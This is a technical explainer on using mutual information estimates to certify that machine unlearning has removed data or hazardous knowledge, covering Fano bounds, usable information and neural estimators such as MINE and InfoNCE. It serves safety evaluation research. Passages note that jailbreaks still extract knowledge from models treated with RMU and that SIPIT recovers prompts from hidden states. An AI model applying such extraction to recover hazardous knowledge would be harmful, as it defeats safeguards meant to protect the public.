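# Whether mutual information estimates can certify that a model has forgotten information

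## What forgetting means and what a certificate must show

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it, or so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge. Demand for it comes from privacy law (above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation), copyright disputes, and concern that models hold knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Two related practices change data rather than models. Redaction deletes or blacks out chosen passages of a document before its release. Sanitisation deletes, replaces or blurs values in a dataset so that people can use it without learning the sensitive parts.

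After an attempt to remove information from a model, someone has to check whether the information is gone. Some researchers check with mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another and is zero when it reveals nothing. They can't read this value directly from a model, so they estimate it from samples, often with a neural network, and the estimator can miss information that is there. Whether a low estimate proves anything depends on what "forgetting" means, which quantities the estimate compares, and whether it tends to be too high or too low.

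### Removing influence and removing knowledge

The forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The usual standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing models with the same distribution as retraining would. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a fixed tolerance.

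A common way to set the tolerance uses two numbers, ε and δ, from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. For every set S of possible models, the definition requires

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a test that flags half of all retrained models can flag at most 55.3% of unlearned ones. In practical terms, as *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) puts it, an adversary who sees the unlearned model cannot draw inferences much more accurately than from a fully retrained one.

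Exact unlearning means that ε and δ are both zero. For non-convex models, such as deep neural networks, the only known way to achieve it is to retrain all or part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Many faster methods exist, but ε and δ are unknown for most of them. Their developers therefore have to measure forgetting rather than prove it, and estimating mutual information is one way to do so.

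Two papers define "strong" unlearning differently, but under both definitions, matching outputs are not enough. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, define it as approximate unlearning in which the internal parameters of the unlearned and retrained models have nearly the same distribution; in weak unlearning, only the final activations match. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, use "strong" for any unlearned model that is indistinguishable from a retrained one, and they look for leftover information in the intermediate layers.

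Retraining a model without the forget set removes that set's influence. But as Yoon and colleagues point out, the retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set, because the same facts appear in the retain set as duplicates, paraphrases or independent accounts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe harder cases in which no copy remains. A model that has learned how phone numbers work may still generate the number its developers deleted. A high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few developers would want to delete the whole curriculum. Experiments in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) support the concern. Language models inferred from hints scattered across their training data that an unnamed city was Paris, then used that fact to answer further questions. Models trained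 only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased.

The mismatch also runs the other way. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must later unlearn them. If the model declines to answer the questions in that dataset, it passes a simple test of forgetting but keeps the reasoning skill it gained. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the removal of a specified forget set, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that set. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On their reading, a lower WMDP score shows that a capability has weakened, but not whether the influence of particular training data has been removed, because the test specifies no forget set and involves no retrained model.

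Removing influence and removing hazardous knowledge set different targets for a measurement. The target for removing influence is whatever level a retrained model shows, which can be well above zero. For example, an image classifier that has never seen a cat still computes features of fur and ears that separate cats from trucks. Matching a retrained model is not enough to show that hazardous knowledge is gone if the retrained model is dangerous too.

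How much knowledge survives retraining depends on how much related material developers remove from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out material related to biological threats before training. The resulting models scored near chance on fill-in-the-blank questions used as a proxy for such knowledge. This is good evidence that broad filtering can remove far more than a list of documents, though the result covers only one set of questions.

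### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity Y, written H(Y), is the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. The mutual information I(Y;Z) is the average drop in the entropy of Y once someone has seen Z:

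I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y|Z) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, after seeing Z. Some authors use natural logarithms and report nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that half of the patients in a hospital's records have a certain diagnosis. An evaluator takes one number from a model for each patient and notes whether it is high or low. The probabilities are these:

| | Number high | Number low | Total |
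|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No diagnosis | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before looking at the number, the evaluator has 1 bit of uncertainty about each patient's diagnosis. After a high number the probability of a diagnosis is 80%, and after a low number it is 20%. Either way 0.722 bits of uncertainty remain, so the number provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the diagnosis.

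Mutual information can also be calculated as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and many estimators use this form. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q. It is the average of log₂(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For mutual information, P is the actual joint distribution of the two quantities, and Q is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. In the table, independence would put 0.25 in each of the four inner cells, so the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.40/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.10/0.25), or 0.542 − 0.264, which is 0.278 bits, as before.

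Mutual information appeals to evaluators because of the data-processing inequality. If someone computes a guess G from Z, with no other access to Y, then I(Y;G) ≤ I(Y;Z), so no calculation on Z can add information about Y. If I(Y;Z) is truly zero, every attack that uses only Z must fail, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing individual attacks can't establish this. An evaluator might run a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal representation. If the attack succeeds, it proves that information is present, but if it fails, a better one might still work.

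The inequality also explains why checks on outputs can mislead. A model computes its outputs from its internal representations, so for a given input the outputs can carry less information about a secret than the representations do, but never more. Jeon and colleagues turned to mutual information after they changed only the final layer of a classifier and found that the modified classifier still did well on the usual output tests.

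The guarantee covers only the measured quantity alone. If a fair coin toss decides whether to flip a secret bit, neither the resulting bit nor the toss alone has any mutual information with the secret, but anyone who has both can recover it perfectly. A network could in principle split a fact between two layers in the same way, and an evaluator who measured each layer separately would find nothing in either. Any claim of forgetting therefore depends on the choice of what to measure.

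### From bits to accuracy

A remainder of 0.01 bits sounds negligible, but the number means little until someone converts it into what an attacker could do. Fano's inequality makes the conversion. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as a matter of asking questions in order. Given a guess at the secret, first ask whether the guess is right. The uncertainty in that answer is h(error), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with the probability of error. If the secret has only two values, the answer settles everything, because a wrong guess points to the other value. The uncertainty that remains after the guess can therefore be no larger than h(error). By the data-processing inequality, it can be no smaller than H(Y) − I(Y;Z). Putting the two together gives

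h(error) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y;Z).

The better-known form of the inequality, for a secret with M equally likely values, is error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M. With M = 2 its right-hand side is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the sharper version for binary secrets. For a balanced binary secret, where H(Y) is 1 bit, it gives these ceilings:

| Mutual information (bits) | Highest possible accuracy |
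|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% |
| 0.278 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% |

The fourth row is the hospital example. An attacker who guesses "diagnosis" whenever the number is high is right 80% of the time, which exactly reaches the ceiling in this case.

When little information remains, the most an attacker can gain over a coin toss shrinks with the square root of that information. Cutting the information a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001 bits, cuts the possible gain only about tenfold, from 18.4 percentage points to 1.9. An evaluator who wants to hold an attacker very close to chance therefore has to show that only a tiny fraction of a bit remains.

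These ceilings apply to accuracy averaged over all cases. A model can leak an average of 0.01 bits per patient by shifting the odds slightly for every patient, or by completely exposing one patient in a hundred, in a way the attacker can recognise, and revealing nothing about the rest. In the second case the attacker's overall accuracy is only 50.5%, well below the ceiling, even though the attacker knows the exposed patients' diagnoses with certainty.

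### What counts as a certificate

The ceiling holds only if the estimate used in the formula is at least as large as the true mutual information. Suppose an estimator, applied to the hospital's model, returned 0.01 bits instead of the true 0.278. The evaluator would report that no attacker could be right more than 56% of the time, but an attacker using the simplest possible rule would be right 80% of the time. An estimate that tends to be too low, or whose error is unknown, is therefore unsuitable for the formula.

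From here on, a certificate means evidence that gives an upper confidence bound on the remaining information under stated assumptions. An upper confidence bound is a number computed from samples by a method whose result is above the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. For example, a bound of 0.01 bits would be a certificate if the method behind it gives a number below the true value in at most 5% of repeated samples, provided that the samples are independent. An estimate of 0.01 bits alone is not a certificate because it has no such guarantee. How far samples can support such a guarantee without strong assumptions is a separate and difficult question.

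An evaluation can give a false alarm, reporting leftover information when there is none, or none beyond what retraining would leave. It can also give a false all-clear, reporting that the information is gone when it remains. Ordinary statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, because they start from the assumption that no information remains and reject it only on strong evidence. If such a test finds nothing, the cause may be successful forgetting, too few samples or a weak method.

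Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers from scratch without the data to be forgotten, each from a different random seed, and used the spread among them as the reference for ideal forgetting. The spread is needed to avoid false alarms, because retrained models differ from one another. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same internal geometry, another retrained model scored 0.800 against the ten on the forgotten class. A model treated with SCRUB, an unlearning method, got every image of that class wrong, as intended, but scored only 0.517, lower than the original model's 0.580 before unlearning.

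Damage to a model also produces a low score of this kind, so the score does not measure leftover knowledge. The method UNSIR scored 0.017 while accuracy on the retained classes fell to 27.55%. When a model falls within the range of the retrained models, Yong and colleagues report "no signature", but they state that this result does not certify complete forgetting or guarantee privacy.

Which error matters more depends on what is at stake. After a false alarm, the developer loses time and money by repeating the unlearning, retraining, or delaying a release. With hazardous knowledge, a false all-clear is much worse, particularly if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies and anyone can keep attacking them for years. A certificate puts a stated limit on this second error, but a bound can be valid and still useless. For example, "at most 1 bit" is true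 of every binary secret, including one that the model reveals in full.

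## Which mutual information is being measured

Mutual information relates two random quantities, and papers on unlearning choose different pairs. Two evaluators can both report "0.01 bits remaining" for the same model when one has measured how much the weights reveal about a fact and the other has measured how much the outputs reveal about where an input came from.

### Three pairs of variables

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count the answer to a question as removed when it has zero mutual information with the unlearned weights. Jeon and colleagues measure the mutual information between one layer's representation of an input and a label for whether the input belongs to the forget set. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, measure it between the model's outputs, or an internal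 representation, and a label for whether the input came from the retain set alone or from a mixture of the retain and forget sets.

| Pair | What is random | What zero would mean | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and the answer to a question | The answer, and chance in training | No use of the weights alone beats guessing, even with further training | Combining the weights with another source, such as an older copy of the model |
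| A layer's representation and a forget-set label | The input | Nobody who sees only this layer can tell forget inputs from others | Reading other layers, rewording prompts, training the model further |
| Outputs and a forget-set indicator | The input and its source | Outputs look the same with and without the forget data | Looking inside the model, or using inputs unlike those in the test |

Measuring mutual information with the weights gives the strongest guarantee, because an attacker who has the weights can compute every representation and output. But the guarantee covers one question at a time. As with the secret bit and the coin toss, weights that reveal nothing about the answer to either of two yes-or-no questions can still reveal whether the answers match.

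Finding little hazardous knowledge in a model's representations is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. RMU is an unlearning method that disturbs a model's representations of harmful prompts. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on models treated with RMU fail to reach high accuracy, yet people can still extract the knowledge with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

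Xu and Strohmer's approach has the practical advantage that an evaluator needs only the released model and the original dataset, not a retrained model. However, the size of the forget set limits how much mutual information the test can measure. Suppose a fair coin picks the source, and forget records make up 1% of the mixture. Even if the outputs identify every forget record, they carry only about 0.005 bits about the source, because 99% of the mixture is retain records. If the evaluator instead compared forget and retain records in equal numbers, the same outputs would carry a full bit. A tolerance of 0.01 bits would be strict in that balanced comparison, but in the mixture test, even outputs that identify every forget record would pass.

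When the target is a retrained model's level of mutual information rather than zero, some information should remain after unlearning. In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) divide the information that a classifier's outputs carry about the input images into two parts. Global information comes from features that many images share, such as the body shape of cats. Subset-specific information comes from details of particular training images, such as one cat's fur pattern. Unlearning some of the cat pictures should remove the fur patterns and keep the body shape. The researchers consider mutual information too hard to estimate directly, so they aim for the unlearned model to be as accurate on the forget set as the original model is on unseen images. This is a workable training target, but two models with equal accuracy can still reveal different amounts of information through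 their predicted probabilities.

### Where the probabilities come from

An evaluator has to specify a probability distribution before mutual information means anything. The World Health Organization's founding year, 1948, and a trained model's parameters are both fixed, so each has zero entropy. Their mutual information is therefore zero, even if the model gives the right date every time. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about training data, since one dataset and one trained model provide only a single sample, from which entropy can't be measured.

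One way is to imagine counterfactual training runs. Some models would train on texts that give the true founding date, and others on texts altered to say 1949. After unlearning, the evaluator would check whether the weights differ predictably between the two groups. Deeb and Roger define removal in these terms, for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. This definition comes closest to the ordinary meaning of forgetting, but each training run provides only one sample. A direct estimate could require hundreds of runs, which is too expensive for a large model.

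Another way is to put random secrets in the training data. The evaluator generates the secrets and so knows their distribution, and a single model provides many samples. Morris and colleagues trained small language models only on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, so anything a model knew about the strings was memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could memorise about 450 megabytes. This capacity is an upper limit on what a model has memorised, but it is far too loose to certify that any particular record is gone. Results for planted secrets also may not apply to facts that a model learned in its main training.

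Evaluators who measure representations or outputs keep the model fixed and draw inputs at random. This option takes the least compute, and thousands of samples need almost none. But the inputs already contain much of the information in question, so the estimate can reflect what is in an input photograph rather than what the model remembers.

Morris and colleagues also offer a measure for a single model and a single text that needs no distribution. It is how much shorter the shortest description of the text becomes when the model is available. To exclude general knowledge, they compare the model with a reference model trained on much broader data. The shortest possible description is uncomputable, so they estimate its length from the probabilities the models give the text. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the model under test gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, the tested model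 has memorised 150 bits of it. Relying on these probabilities is a serious limitation for unlearning, because a model that has learned to give the passage a low probability will score zero even if brief further training would bring the passage back.

### When every model has the same score

Most network layers are deterministic, meaning that the same input X always produces the same representation Z. If different inputs also always produce different representations, someone with unlimited computing power could work back from Z to X. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed what follows, using the early language model BERT as their example. For any label Y, the data-processing inequality applies in both directions, from X to Z and back. Therefore

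I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z;Y) ≥ I(X;Y),

and the two quantities must be equal.

This argument holds regardless of what the network has learned. Suppose half of the test inputs belong to the forget set and anyone could tell which ones from their content. Then I(X;Y) is 1 bit, and so is I(Z;Y) for the original model, the unlearned model, the retrained model and even a network with random weights. A perfect estimator would give all four the same score, so any differences between a real estimator's scores reflect something other than the amount of information.

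For language models, the assumption that layers lose nothing is well supported. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, different prompts almost surely produce different representations at the last position of the prompt. The squared distance between any two prompts' representations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing on it. It isn't zero everywhere, because the paper constructs weights that give the two prompts different representations. The paper also shows that ordinary training steps do not push the weights onto the thin set.

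Nikolaou and colleagues then compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same representation. Their algorithm SIPIT rebuilds a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, trying candidates until one produces the observed representation. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from the small language model GPT-2. SIPIT needs the representations at all positions, not only the last. They conclude that the information is still present in such representations even when a probe finds nothing. The same argument probably applies to unlearning methods that change weights by gradient steps, though the proof covers only ordinary training.

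An older debate shows how estimates of mutual information can fall when the true value cannot. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and calculated the mutual information between layers and inputs from the binned values. The estimated information about the input rose during training and then fell. Supporters of their theory believed that this "compression" explained why networks perform well on new data.

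In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the fall in networks whose neurons use the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends. They found no fall with ReLU, a common function that leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. As tanh neurons learn larger weights, more of their outputs land in the bins at the two ends, which lowers the binned estimate. The network does no binning, so the choice of bins is arbitrary. Saxe and colleagues also describe networks that compute exactly the same function but have different mutual information estimates.

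Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the apparent loss of information in the binned estimates was clustering, as representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together. The test used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true mutual information was 12 bits throughout training, and the estimates approached that value as the bins got smaller. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) likewise reports that estimates for deterministic networks often reflect geometry and that the results depend on the estimator.

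The debate concerned information about the whole input, which is infinite when inputs vary continuously. Information about a forget-set label can't exceed the label's entropy, so it is finite. But geometry can still affect the estimate. If the estimate falls after unlearning, the representations of the forget inputs may have moved closer to those of other inputs. That can make them harder to pick out, but a more sensitive method might still separate them.

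Goldfeld and colleagues proposed adding random noise to every hidden neuron, so that very small differences between representations disappear and the mutual information depends on what the network has learned. A small amount of noise barely changed accuracy on a test of handwritten digits, where a network without noise made 50 errors on average and one with a noise level of 0.1 made 51. At a noise level of 0.5, the errors rose to about 2,200.

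This works if the noise is a permanent part of the released model. If the evaluator adds it only for the measurement, the attacker will read the clean representation. By the data-processing inequality, the clean version holds at least as much information as the noisy one, so the noisy measurement gives no upper limit on what the attacker can learn. Sample size is also an obstacle. For one of their plots, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to meet their error guarantee. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

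Layers do lose information in some cases:

- **The activation function merges inputs.** *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) lists tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU among the functions that preserve everything. Ordinary ReLU and step functions can merge different inputs. In a one-neuron example by Saxe and colleagues, ReLU turns half of all inputs into zero. A wide layer has many such neurons, though, and two photographs would have to agree on all of them to become indistinguishable.
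- **Someone builds in a collision.** If a developer gives two words exactly the same starting vector, no later layer can tell them apart. Rounding can also merge values in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 8 bits.
- **The model releases only a coarse result.** A classifier that reports one of ten classes and nothing else can reveal at most 3.3 bits per input.

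The problem does not affect the mutual information between weights and a fact in the same way. In that case the randomness comes from the training data, and a model retrained without the fact, or anything related to it, has zero information about it. Saxe and colleagues note that treating the weights as random may avoid the difficulty. Estimating the mutual information this way again requires many training runs.

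### Information that is present but hard to extract

Encrypted text shows why ordinary mutual information can be the wrong quantity to measure. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) considers a message encrypted with RSA, a system whose encryption key can be public. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover the message from the encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But someone who tries to judge the topic from the encrypted version without decrypting it will do little better than guessing.

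Xu and colleagues define a quantity that reflects this difference. The evaluator first chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Each predictor f looks at z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to every possible value y. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the lowest average penalty that any member can achieve:

H_V(Y|Z) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[z](y).

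H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that see no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. A smaller family extracts at most that much, provided that it includes all the predictors that give the same probabilities for every z.

Processing can increase usable information. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four equal-sized clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. A hidden attribute is "yes" for the top-right and bottom-left clusters and "no" for the other two. No straight line separates yes from no, so a linear predictor extracts 0 bits, even though a point's position fully determines the attribute. If a classifier first labels each point with its quadrant, a linear predictor can recover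 the full bit from those labels.

The classifier added no information about the attribute, but it performed computation that the linear predictor could not, just as decryption does for a reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this as making existing information more usable. The data-processing inequality holds for ordinary mutual information but not for usable information.

Usable information can differ between the original, unlearned and retrained models even when no layer loses any information, and it is easier to bound from samples than ordinary mutual information. Both are good reasons to certify it instead. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the estimation error that depends on the number of samples, the complexity of the family of predictors and how extreme their predictions can be. An evaluator can add this limit to the estimate to get an upper confidence bound for that family.

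The bound may still be too loose to help. If predictors never assign a probability below 1%, then with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, one part of the error limit is about 0.36 bits, before accounting for the family's complexity. Reducing that part to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million samples. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator has found the best predictor in the family for the data. Finding it is a standard calculation for linear classifiers, but training a neural network may miss it.

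The main drawback is that the guarantee covers only predictors in the family. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for changing representations so that no linear predictor can extract a chosen concept, but a nonlinear one may still succeed. Xu and colleagues tested features trained by other methods to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of neural network. On three standard datasets, the features generally hid the attribute well from that type, but other types could recover more of it.

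The guarantee can also fail after further processing. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that when the data form separate regions like the four clusters, a classifier with enough classes can reveal almost the entire hidden bit, even though no linear predictor could read it from the original representation. They also proved that this leak cannot happen with only two classes, under some further assumptions. A network's later layers process the representation further, so certifying one layer against linear probes does not certify the whole model.

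Usable information is a defensible concept because real attackers also have limited computing power. Modern cryptographers accept this kind of limit, and count a message as secure if no feasible computation can recover it, even if unlimited computation could. But this does not justify the families that evaluators usually choose. Cryptographers consider every efficient algorithm, whereas an evaluator may consider only networks with two layers. An attacker can read the evaluation and then pick a method outside the chosen family.

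The feasibility of recovering text can also change quickly. Nikolaou and colleagues compared SIPIT with an earlier method, HardPrompts, for recovering text from GPT-2. SIPIT recovered all of the text, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average, while HardPrompts ran for about 6,100 seconds per prompt and recovered none. An evaluator who had only HardPrompts could have concluded that recovering the text was impractical. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the problem has one correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

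A weak family may miss information that an attacker would find, but as the family grows, the usable information approaches ordinary mutual information, which can be the same for every model. The evaluator therefore needs a family broad enough to include plausible attacks, and should apply the same family to a retrained model. A limited family is easier to justify when attackers have only brief, monitored access to a model than when they can download the weights and work on them for years.

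### Telling memory from topic

Suppose a developer wants a language model to forget 1,000 articles on virology, and the retain set is general web text. A probe that separates the two sets with 95% accuracy may have learned only to recognise virology. It could do equally well with a model that had never seen the articles, because the words reveal the topic. The high score would then not be evidence that the model remembers the articles. The developer could lower it by damaging the model's ability to recognise virology, without removing any memory of the articles themselves.

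A fairer test compares the forgotten articles with similar articles that the model never saw. Spartalis and colleagues' method assumes that the forget set and a set of unseen images have the same mix of visual features and classes. In practice, they say, similar images are enough, and these can be synthetic. If the forgotten images show cats, for example, the unseen ones should too. Any remaining difference in the model's responses is then more likely to come from memory, though a probe may still be detecting differences in date, style or source.

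Matching is harder when the forget set is a whole class, as in many experiments with image classifiers. If that class is "cat", a probe for forget-set membership is also a probe for cats. Adjusting for class afterwards does not help. *Data Checklist* describes a conditional form of usable information that measures what a predictor gains beyond an attribute it is already given. But the class fully determines the forget-set label here, so the result is zero however much the model remembers.

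A retrained model provides the most direct control, because it can recognise topics but has no memory of the removed records. If it scores as high as the unlearned model, the unlearned model's score is not evidence of leftover memory. Without a retrained model, evaluators can use controls from research on what language models encode about grammar. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends comparing a probe with a randomised control instead of relying on its raw score. Pimentel and colleagues subtract the information that a simpler representation provides, such as one that identifies each word but ignores its context.

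Pimentel and colleagues tested how well BERT's representations reveal parts of speech in eleven languages. As a control, they used fastText, a simple set of word vectors that ignores context. BERT scored higher than fastText in only five of the languages. Most of what the probe had found was available from the words alone, so a raw score can greatly exaggerate what BERT adds. In Turkish, BERT scored lower than the control by about 4% of the total uncertainty, although in theory its representations contain everything the word vectors do. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such negative results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. When an unlearning evaluator subtracts a control score, a difference near zero may likewise reflect a poorly trained probe as easily as successful forgetting.

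## How neural estimators work and where they err

One way to estimate mutual information is to train a probe, but many evaluators instead use a neural estimator, which is meant to estimate ordinary mutual information rather than usable information. A neural estimator still relies on a trained network. Some errors push the estimate down and others push it up, so how to interpret a low result depends on the estimator.

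### Scoring real and shuffled pairs

Most neural estimators use the Kullback-Leibler form of mutual information, which compares the joint distribution, P, with the distribution under independence, Q. An evaluator rarely knows either distribution but can draw samples from both. In the hospital example, each patient's diagnosis paired with the model's number for that patient is a sample from P, and shuffling the numbers among patients gives samples from Q. A neural network called the critic gives every pair a score, T(y,z), and training raises the scores of real pairs relative to shuffled ones.

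The Donsker-Varadhan bound, named after two mathematicians, converts these scores into information:

I(Y;Z) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T].

Here E_P is the average over real pairs, E_Q is the average over shuffled pairs, and the result is in nats. The inequality holds for any critic T and becomes an equality when T is ln(P/Q) plus any constant. The right-hand side is therefore a variational lower bound. If the averages are exact, training can raise it to the true value but not beyond.

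In the hospital example, P/Q is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 when the number matches the diagnosis (high with a diagnosis, low without one) and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 when it does not. The best critic scores matching pairs ln 1.6 = 0.470 and mismatched pairs ln 0.4 = −0.916. The average over real pairs is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, and the second term of the bound is ln 1 = 0, so the bound is 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits, which is the true value. A half-trained critic with scores half that size would give 0.215 bits. A critic that has learned nothing and gives every pair the same score would give exactly zero, so an estimate of zero can come from either an untrained critic or a model with no information left to find.

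Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, turned the bound into a widely used estimator called MINE. It repeats four steps until the critic stops improving:

1. Draw a batch of real pairs.
2. Draw a separate batch of z values and attach them to the same y values, which gives pairs from Q.
3. Compute the bound from the two batch averages.
4. Adjust the critic's weights to raise the bound.

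The logarithm makes adjustments based on small batches slightly biased, so MINE smooths the average of e^T over recent batches. In tests on Gaussian variables with known mutual information, MINE's estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true values for a single pair of variables. With 20 dimensions, MINE did markedly better than an older method based on distances between neighbouring points. Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE's estimate approaches the true value given a suitable network and enough samples. They also gave a formula for how many samples are enough, but the proof of that formula contains an error.

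The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, does without the logarithm:

I(Y;Z) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)].

Batch averages of this expression are unbiased, but for any given critic its value is never higher than the Donsker-Varadhan bound. The critic must also get the overall level of its scores right, because the best critic is now 1 + ln(P/Q). In the hospital example, a critic that left out the 1 would still rank every pair correctly, but the bound would be −0.25 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so a lower bound below zero doesn't help determine how much information remains.

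### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE turns the critic's task into a multiple-choice question. The evaluator takes K real pairs. For each y, the critic scores all K values of z, only one of which is the true partner. The estimate is the average over the K questions of

log( K × e^T(true partner) / sum of e^T over all K candidates ).

An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed log K, where K is the number of candidates, because the sum includes the true partner, so the true partner's share of the total can't exceed 1. With K = 64, the limit is 6 bits, even if the critic is perfect and the true mutual information is higher.

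The estimate falls short even below this ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that when the true value is I bits, InfoNCE gives at most

I − log₂(1 + (2^I − 1)/K).

If the true mutual information is 2 bits, the limit is 1.19 bits at K = 4 and 1.93 bits at K = 64. The limit stays below the true value for every finite K because InfoNCE bounds a different divergence. Ryu and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information.

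InfoNCE's shortfall is negligible when the true value is near zero. At K = 64 and a true value of 0.01 bits, the limit is 0.0098 bits. The ceiling also does not affect estimates for a forget-set label, which holds at most 1 bit. It matters for larger quantities, such as how much a model reveals about a memorised passage. If unlearning reduced that from 40 bits to 10, InfoNCE with K = 64 could give about 6 bits both times, and the improvement would not show. A larger K raises the ceiling slowly and requires more computation, because the critic has to score K² pairs.

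### Variance and the clipped estimator SMILE

MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but their results can vary greatly from batch to batch. Both need the average of e^T over shuffled pairs, which for the best critic means averaging the ratio P/Q. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that with n shuffled pairs the variance of this average is at least

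(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is in nats. The proof has two steps. The ratio averages 1 under Q, so its variance there equals its average under P, minus 1. The average of any positive quantity is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, and the average logarithm of P/Q under P is I. NWJ has at least this much variance at any sample size, and MINE does when n is large.

The variance comes from rare shuffled pairs that happen to look real and have enormous ratios. The average is too low in a batch with none of these pairs and too high in a batch with one. To keep the variance steady, n must grow exponentially with the mutual information. By a related theorem, no method that assumes nothing about the data can guarantee a lower bound much above ln N from N samples.

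Song and Ermon proposed SMILE, which limits the effect of these rare pairs by clipping:

estimate = E_P[T] − ln E_Q[clip(e^T, e^−τ, e^τ)].

The clip function replaces any value outside the range from e^−τ to e^τ with the nearest endpoint. A smaller τ reduces the variance but can add bias. In tests on Gaussian data, some of it cubed to make the relationship nonlinear, SMILE's variance was up to nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's for a similar bias.

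However, SMILE is no longer a lower bound, so it can overestimate mutual information. Suppose τ is 5 and the critic gives every pair, real or shuffled, a score of 10. The first term is 10 and the clipped second term is 5, so the estimate is 5 nats even if the variables are independent. Song and Ermon train the critic to classify pairs as real or shuffled, which should prevent such an extreme case, but smaller errors of this kind remain possible.

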